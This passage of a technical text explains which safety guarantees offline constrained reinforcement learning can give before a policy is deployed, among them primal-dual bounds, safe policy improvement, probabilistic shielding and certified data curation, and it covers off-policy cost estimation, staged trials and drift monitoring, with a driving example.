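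## Deciding what can be guaranteed before use

Most of the scores in the last section came from running finished policies in a simulator. An engineer with only a log may want some assurance before the policy runs at all. Researchers have proved several kinds of guarantee for this situation, and they cover different things:

| What the guarantee covers | What it promises | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
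| Expected cost | The average cost is within the limit, or only slightly above it | The cost of any single episode |
| Comparison with a trusted policy | The new policy earns about as much as the old one, or more | Whether the old policy was safe |
| Allowed actions | After each allowed action, a safe way to continue probably exists | Risk that builds up over many allowed actions |
| Training data | At most a stated share of the episodes broke the limit | What a policy trained on them will do |

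These guarantees hold with probability 1 − δ, where δ is the chance that the data happen to be misleading. If δ is 0.1, a guarantee may fail for up to one in ten randomly drawn datasets.

### The policy's expected cost

Hong, Li and Tewari (2023), in *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a Lagrangian method called PDCA. They prove that, with enough data and under certain assumptions, the trained policy π satisfies

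C(π) ≤ κ + ε and R(π) ≥ R(π*) − ε

with probability at least 1 − δ, ignoring constant factors. C and R are the average discounted cost and reward, π* is the best policy within the limit κ, and ε is the error the engineer accepts. The number of recorded steps this takes is of the order of

K² · L / ((1 − γ)⁴ · φ² · ε²)

L grows logarithmically with the number of candidate policies and value functions. φ measures the room under the limit, because some policy must have a cost at least φ / (1 − γ) below κ. K measures coverage. It is the root mean square, over the log, of the correction w from COptiDICE, which compares how often the new policy and the log visit each state and action.

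In the COptiDICE example, the recorded drivers spent 20% of their time at junctions and the new policy spent 40%, so K² is 0.2 × 2² + 0.8 × 0.75² = 1.25. If the drivers had spent only 0.2% of their time there, K² would be about 80, and the method would need 64 times as much data.

Even with good coverage, the formula gives about a trillion steps when γ is 0.99, φ is 0.05, L is 20, ε is 1 and K² is 1.25, while all of DSRL holds fewer than 100 million. The earlier bound by Le and colleagues has (1 − γ)¹⁰ in place of (1 − γ)⁴, which makes it a trillion times worse at this γ, other things being equal. The theorem helps show which quantities matter, but it requires too much data for anyone to use it to approve a driving policy.

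It also doesn't cover the neural-network version of PDCA, which is the one people would run in practice. On four BulletSafetyGym tasks from DSRL, that version's average cost was 2.3 to 3.5 times the limit.

### Training to a stricter limit

The theorem allows the cost to exceed κ slightly. Hong and colleagues remove this excess by giving the algorithm a limit of κ − η, where η is of the same order as ε. For example, if the excess is at most 0.5, training to a limit of 9.5 keeps the cost within 10. The amount of data needed stays of the same order, and the policy remains nearly optimal.

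Choosing η is difficult because the true excess depends on constants and coverage that the engineer doesn't know. A larger margin is safer but loses reward. In the log of ten drives, lowering the limit from 10 to 7 would exclude drive D and reduce the best recorded reward within the limit from 38 to 30. The engineer can roughly estimate this loss from the cost-reward plot, but needs a trial to find out whether the margin was large enough.

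As in Le and colleagues' method, the guarantee applies to a random mixture of the policies from all rounds, not to the last policy alone.

### Needing data for only one good policy

PDCA needs a log that covers every candidate policy, including bad ones that appear only briefly during training, because it has to estimate each one's cost to set the multiplier.

*A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (Hong and Tewari, 2024) requires the data to cover only one optimal policy, a condition called partial coverage, but it also assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. For d features, its theorem for reward requires a number of steps that grows with d³ / ε², and the paper extends the algorithm to constraints. Assuming linearity makes proofs easier, but in traffic, for example, the probability of every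 next state can't be expected to be linear in a simple list of 20 features.

Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, drop the linear assumption. Their method, PDOCRL, trains the policy together with a set of weights on the recorded steps, and estimates reward and cost from the weighted data. It therefore doesn't have to evaluate each intermediate policy separately. Rewritten for a cost limit, their result is

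(1 − γ) · C(π) ≤ (1 − γ) · κ + e

where e shrinks in proportion to K* / √n. K* is the largest ratio between how often the optimal policy and the log visit any state-action pair, and n is the number of recorded steps. The reward falls short of the optimum by at most e on the same scale. These are averages per step, so with γ at 0.99, an e of 0.01 allows a total excess of 1. Halving e takes four times as much data.

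| Result | What the log must cover | What the models must be able to represent |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Every candidate policy | Values of every candidate policy; weights for an optimal one |
| Hong and Tewari | One optimal policy | Rewards and transitions, as linear functions of known features |
| Ko and colleagues | One optimal policy | Values of every candidate policy; weights for an optimal one |

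Ko and colleagues also prove that a common shortcut, used by COptiDICE, can fail: learning weights first and then imitating the weighted actions. Even in a problem with two states and two actions, the imitation step can return a poor policy from good weights, with a probability that doesn't shrink as the log grows. In their experiments, a version that learned the weights first and extracted a policy afterwards had an average normalised cost of 1.96, against 0.30 for PDOCRL.

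PDOCRL stayed within the cost limit on all eight BulletSafetyGym tasks, but its normalised reward was 0.10 or less on four of them, so part of its safety comes from reward collapse.

### Which assumptions an engineer can check

The easiest condition to check is that some policy has a cost clearly below the limit. If one cautious driver recorded 200 trips with an average cost of 4, and the limit is 10, that average is far enough below the limit, provided the learner can represent a policy that drives like that person.

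Coverage is harder to check because the theorems refer to an optimal policy that nobody has found. Ko and colleagues require the engineer to supply an upper limit on K*. Once a policy is trained, the engineer can check how often it proposes actions that are rare in the log for the recorded states, but this check doesn't cover any new states the policy would reach.

We cannot confirm from the log that the critics can represent the true values. Held-out episodes can show that a critic fits the behaviour policy badly, but a good fit to that policy is only weak evidence of a good fit to others. The theorems also assume that recorded steps are independent samples, but consecutive steps from the same drive are not independent. For estimating how often drives go wrong, a log of 100,000 steps from 100 drives is closer to 100 independent observations than to 100,000.

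### Staying close to a trusted policy

Many companies already have a controller that works acceptably. Safe policy improvement aims to replace it with one that is not much worse, and hopefully better. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, state the goal as

P(R(π) ≥ R(π_b) − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ

where π_b is the existing policy, called the baseline, and ζ is the loss of reward that the engineer tolerates.

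"Safe" in this name refers to reward. If the baseline has an average cost of 14 and the limit is 10, a policy that satisfies this formula may exceed the limit by just as much. Using negative cost as the reward would give a similar guarantee for cost, but only relative to the baseline.

Guaranteeing a tight improvement takes far more data than most logs contain. SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), which Laroche and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a practical compromise. It keeps the baseline's behaviour wherever the data are thin:

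1. Count how often the log contains each action in each state.
2. If the count is at or below a threshold, keep the baseline's probability for that action.
3. Give all the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value.
4. Estimate the values again for the new policy, and repeat until nothing changes.

Suppose that the log contains 100 visits to one state, where a truck ahead is slowing down, and the threshold is 10:

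| Action | Times recorded | Baseline's probability | Estimated future reward | SPIBB's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 50 | 50% | 10 | 0% |
| Follow slowly | 30 | 30% | 14 | 95% |
| Overtake | 15 | 15% | 12 | 0% |
| Swerve onto the shoulder | 5 | 5% | 40 | 5% |

The estimate of 40 for swerving rests on five examples. A method that simply maximised reward would always swerve, while SPIBB swerves exactly as often as the baseline did. Where the log has few examples, SPIBB is therefore only as safe as its baseline. If the baseline's rare actions are dangerous, SPIBB keeps them because they are rare, whereas CPQ avoids unfamiliar actions.

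Counting also works only if states repeat. In a log of real driving, the same combination of speed, position and traffic almost never occurs twice, so an engineer would have to group similar states and accept the errors this introduces.

### Blocking actions that may be unsafe

Galesloot and colleagues add a shield, which removes some actions from the policy's choices. Ordinary shields need a model of how the system behaves. Theirs estimates the transition probabilities from the log, but the engineer must still supply a list of unsafe states, a list of target states, and a map of which transitions are possible. This information is easy to write down for a grid with holes in it, but producing it for traffic may be most of the work.

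The method first puts an interval around the estimated probability of each transition, with a half-width of

√(ln(2/δ′) / (2N))

N is the number of times the log contains that action in that state, and δ′ is the overall δ divided by the number of possible transitions. The method then calculates, for every action, the worst-case probability of reaching a target state without first entering an unsafe one. This calculation uses the least favourable probabilities inside the intervals and assumes that the safest available actions follow. The shield allows an action only if this probability is above 1 − θ, where θ is the tolerated risk.

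Suppose a problem has 800 possible transitions, with δ = 0.1 and θ = 0.2. If a manoeuvre led to 2 crashes in 100 attempts from a given state, the half-width is 0.22. The crash probability could be as high as 0.24, so the shield blocks the manoeuvre. With 20 crashes in 1,000 attempts, the half-width is 0.07 and the crash probability is at most 0.09, so the shield allows the manoeuvre if it carries no other risk.

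With probability at least 1 − δ, every action that passes this test leaves a way to continue with a risk of at most θ. But the policy doesn't have to continue that way, so small risks can add up over many allowed actions, as they do with run-time switches. Galesloot and colleagues ignore past risk to keep the calculation manageable. In states where no action passes, they allow the action closest to the threshold and others nearly as good, so the guarantee doesn't hold there.

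The shield also fixes SPIBB's weakness with rare actions. If the shield blocks swerving in the example above, the baseline's 5% chance of swerving moves to the other three actions before SPIBB starts, and the final policy always follows slowly.

The experiments used four small simulated problems, with 1,000 runs for each setting. The largest problem was a simplified Pacman maze with about 118,000 states. Shielding helped most when data were scarce. In the maze, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. On a frozen lake with holes, shielded policies trained on little data avoided the holes but failed to reach the goal. Those trained on more data reached it.

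The researchers infer safety from average reward, which is indirect evidence. In these problems, only unsafe states have negative rewards, so a policy with a negative average must sometimes enter them. A policy with a positive average may also enter them, because rewards for reaching the goal can offset a few failures.

More data can also weaken the shield. As the intervals shrink, more actions pass the same threshold θ, and on some problems this made the shielded baseline worse. An engineer should set θ from the risk people accept, instead of tuning it on a small dataset and keeping that value as the data grows.

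### Certifying the training data

A different approach is to check what the policy learns from. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, select a subset of the log and guarantee that at most a chosen share of it is unsafe. An episode counts as unsafe if its total cost exceeds the limit. The method doesn't need a cost at every step:

1. Someone compares pairs of short clips and says which is safer. A network learns a value for each state, such that the safer clip tends to have the higher total.
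2. The method scores each episode by the average value of its states.
3. Someone labels 200 randomly chosen episodes with a yes or no: did the episode exceed the limit?
4. Starting with the top 15% of episodes by score, an exact test checks whether the unsafe share is at most α. If the selection passes, the method tests the top 20%, and so on up to 70%. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last selection that passed.
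5. A policy imitates the selected episodes.

If even the top 15% fails, the method refuses to certify anything. It then returns a cautious selection, marked as uncertified.

The main experiments set α at 0.25 and δ at 0.1. Suppose a log has 2,000 episodes, so the top 15% contains 300, and 30 of the 200 labelled episodes fall among them. The test assumes the mildest case that would break the rule, which is 76 unsafe episodes out of 300. It then calculates how likely a random 30 would be to contain as few unsafe ones as the labels show:

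| Unsafe among the 30 labelled | Share | Probability if 76 of 300 are unsafe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13% | 0.080 | Pass, because it is below 0.1 |
| 5 | 17% | 0.177 | Fail |

Five unsafe episodes are well under 25% of the sample, but the test still fails because the low count could easily be due to chance. With so few labels, a selection passes only if its observed unsafe rate is far below α. On PointGoal1, where a simple robot moves to goals, 200 labels gave a certificate about two-thirds of the time, and raising that to 90% would take 360. If every selection really contains more than 25% unsafe episodes, more labels don't help.

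A certificate is also less reliable when certificates are rare. The method limits the chance of issuing a false certificate to δ = 10%, but the share of issued certificates that are false can be higher. That share is at most δ divided by the certification rate. The bound is about 15% at a rate of 0.65, but at a rate of 0.1 or below it is 100% or more and therefore useless. In repeated draws on PointGoal1, about 7% of certificates were false. On AntVelocity, the method certified less than 1% of the time, and every one of those certificates was false.

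### What the certificate is worth

The resulting policies met the cost limit on 12 of 15 DSRL tasks, as many as BC-Safe, which needs a label for every episode. But only four tasks received a certificate. On the other eight successful tasks, the policy learned from an uncertified selection, so most of the success came from the scoring and the cautious fallback.

CDT, the transformer that takes a requested cost, exceeded the cost limit of 25 on two navigation tasks when trained on the full log. Its average costs were about 38 on CarGoal1 and 36 on PointGoal1, and requesting a lower cost hardly helped. Haroon and Fleming retrained it on three certified selections for each of the four certified tasks, with three seeds per selection, and all 36 runs were within the limit. CDT was already safe with the full log on the other two tasks, so it went from unsafe to safe in 18 of the 36 runs. When they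 loosened α to 0.40, CDT broke the limit again on every navigation task for at least one selection.

It is easy to mistake the certificate for a statement about the policy. On SwimmerVelocity, only 14.5% of the selected episodes were unsafe, comfortably below 25%, but the policy's average cost was about 59 with a limit of 20. BC-Safe, which copies only episodes within the limit, also failed on three of the 15 tasks. Haroon and Fleming mention a bound that connects the two:

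policy cost ≤ cost of the selected behaviour + 2T² · c · e

T is the number of steps, c is the highest cost of one step, and e is the average imitation error. If T is 1,000, c is 1 and e is only 0.0001, the last term is 200.

Imitating a clean selection can also earn too little reward to be useful. On the running task with a drone, imitating the cautious selection earned a reward of 42, compared with 383 for imitating the whole log. The comparisons and labels came from the simulator's own costs, so the experiments don't show how well the method works when people provide them, since people will disagree about some clips.

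The case for selecting whole episodes, instead of weighting individual steps, is stronger. In a ten-step corridor where 20% of drivers always act safely and the rest act safely 70% of the time at each step, 76% of the actions at each step are safe. A policy that copies all the drivers therefore completes the corridor safely only 0.76¹⁰ ≈ 6% of the time, while one that copies only the fully safe drives always completes it safely. Weights on steps can fix this only if they grow with the length of the corridor.

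### Estimating the new policy's cost from the log

Before any trial, an engineer can use off-policy evaluation to estimate what the finished policy would cost. There are three common ways:

- **Train a cost critic for the finished policy.** With the policy fixed, a critic learns its future cost from the log, and the engineer averages the predictions at the start of episodes. Errors can spread from step to step, as they do during training.
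- **Weight whole episodes.** Each recorded episode counts in proportion to how much likelier the new policy is to take all its actions. These ratios multiply, so if the new policy is 10% likelier to take each of 100 actions, the episode gets a weight of nearly 14,000. A few episodes can then determine the whole estimate.
- **Weight single steps.** The correction w replaces the long product with one ratio per step, but someone has to estimate it.

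Hong and colleagues give the error that a good estimator should achieve, which is of the order of

K / (1 − γ) · √(L/n)

With γ at 0.99, L at 20 and a million recorded steps, the error is about 0.9 if K is 2, ignoring constants. If K is 20, it is about 9, nearly as large as a limit of 10. In general, n weighted steps are equivalent to roughly n / K² ordinary steps, so with K at 20, a million steps are equivalent to about 2,500.

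If this effective number, calculated from the estimated weights, is low, the estimate is unreliable. The estimate can be unreliable even when the number is high, because a state that never appears in the log gets no weight, however often the new policy would go there.

A more direct test uses a policy with a known cost. The evaluator removes one driver's trips from the log, trains a policy to imitate that driver from a few of those trips, and estimates the driver's cost using only the other drivers' data. If the estimate is 6 but the removed trips had an average cost of 13, there is little reason to trust the estimator on a new policy. Running two different estimators and using the higher result also helps. An estimated cost above the limit is a good reason to reject a policy, but a low estimate justifies only a careful trial.

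### Trials in stages

In the first stage, which can be free of risk, the new policy computes actions while the existing controller drives, and the engineer records where the two differ. This reveals software faults and unfamiliar actions, but not what those actions would lead to. Later stages can use a simulator or a closed track, then a few supervised routes, then more of them. Before the policy acts, the engineer needs to have a fallback ready that is safe at the point of handover.

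Each stage needs a number of episodes and a rule for passing, both fixed in advance. If a supervisor takes over to prevent a collision, that should count as a violation, because otherwise the supervisor's skill makes the policy look safe.

The experiments by Haroon and Fleming give an idea of the numbers involved. They ran each finished policy for another 2,000 episodes and calculated an upper bound on its average cost:

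bound = measured average + √(2V · ln(2/δ) / n) + 7M · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

V is the variance of the episode costs and M is the highest possible cost of an episode, here 1,000. With δ at 0.1, the last term alone is about 71 for 100 episodes and 3.5 for 2,000. With 100 episodes, the bound could therefore never show that a policy meets a limit of 20, even if every episode had zero cost. With 2,000 episodes, the bound was within the limit for every training run on 10 of the 15 tasks. On CarButton2, the average cost was 18.4, below the limit of 25, but the bound was 26.1.

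It helps to reduce M, for example by ending a trial episode as soon as its cost reaches 50. The resulting bound applies to operation under the same stopping rule.

The trial must also use the exact policy that will go into service. On PointCircle1, five training runs with the same method produced two policies with average costs of about 59 and 28, and three with average costs between 5 and 7. Statistics about the training data were too weakly related to cost to identify the high-cost runs beforehand.

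For the policies trained on selected data, the upper bound on the share of episodes over the limit was 22% when results were pooled across all 15 tasks. If single episodes matter, the passing rule should include that share or the worst episodes, as well as the average.

Testing one policy after another until one passes weakens the evidence, just as choosing a configuration by its test score does. Using a stricter δ for each attempt compensates for this but requires longer trials.

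### Watching for changed conditions

All these guarantees assume that conditions stay as they were when the data were collected. The shield's intervals describe the old transition probabilities, and a trial in summer gives little evidence about driving on ice. New tyres, a repainted junction or other drivers reacting to the new policy could make the results outdated.

Cost is the most direct thing to monitor. Suppose 5% of episodes exceeded the limit in the trial, and 12 of the next 100 exceed it in use. At the old rate, 12 or more would do so by chance only about 0.4% of the time, so something has probably changed. Repeating this test every day will produce some false alarms, and the engineer should account for them when setting the alarm level.

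Cost rises only after harm has occurred. Unfamiliar states, more frequent handovers to the fallback, and actual costs that drift above the critic's predictions can give earlier warning. It is best to decide in advance how to respond to an alarm, such as by returning to the old controller or restricting the policy to roads where its results still hold. The new recordings can go into the next dataset, but retraining on them produces a different policy, which needs its own trial.
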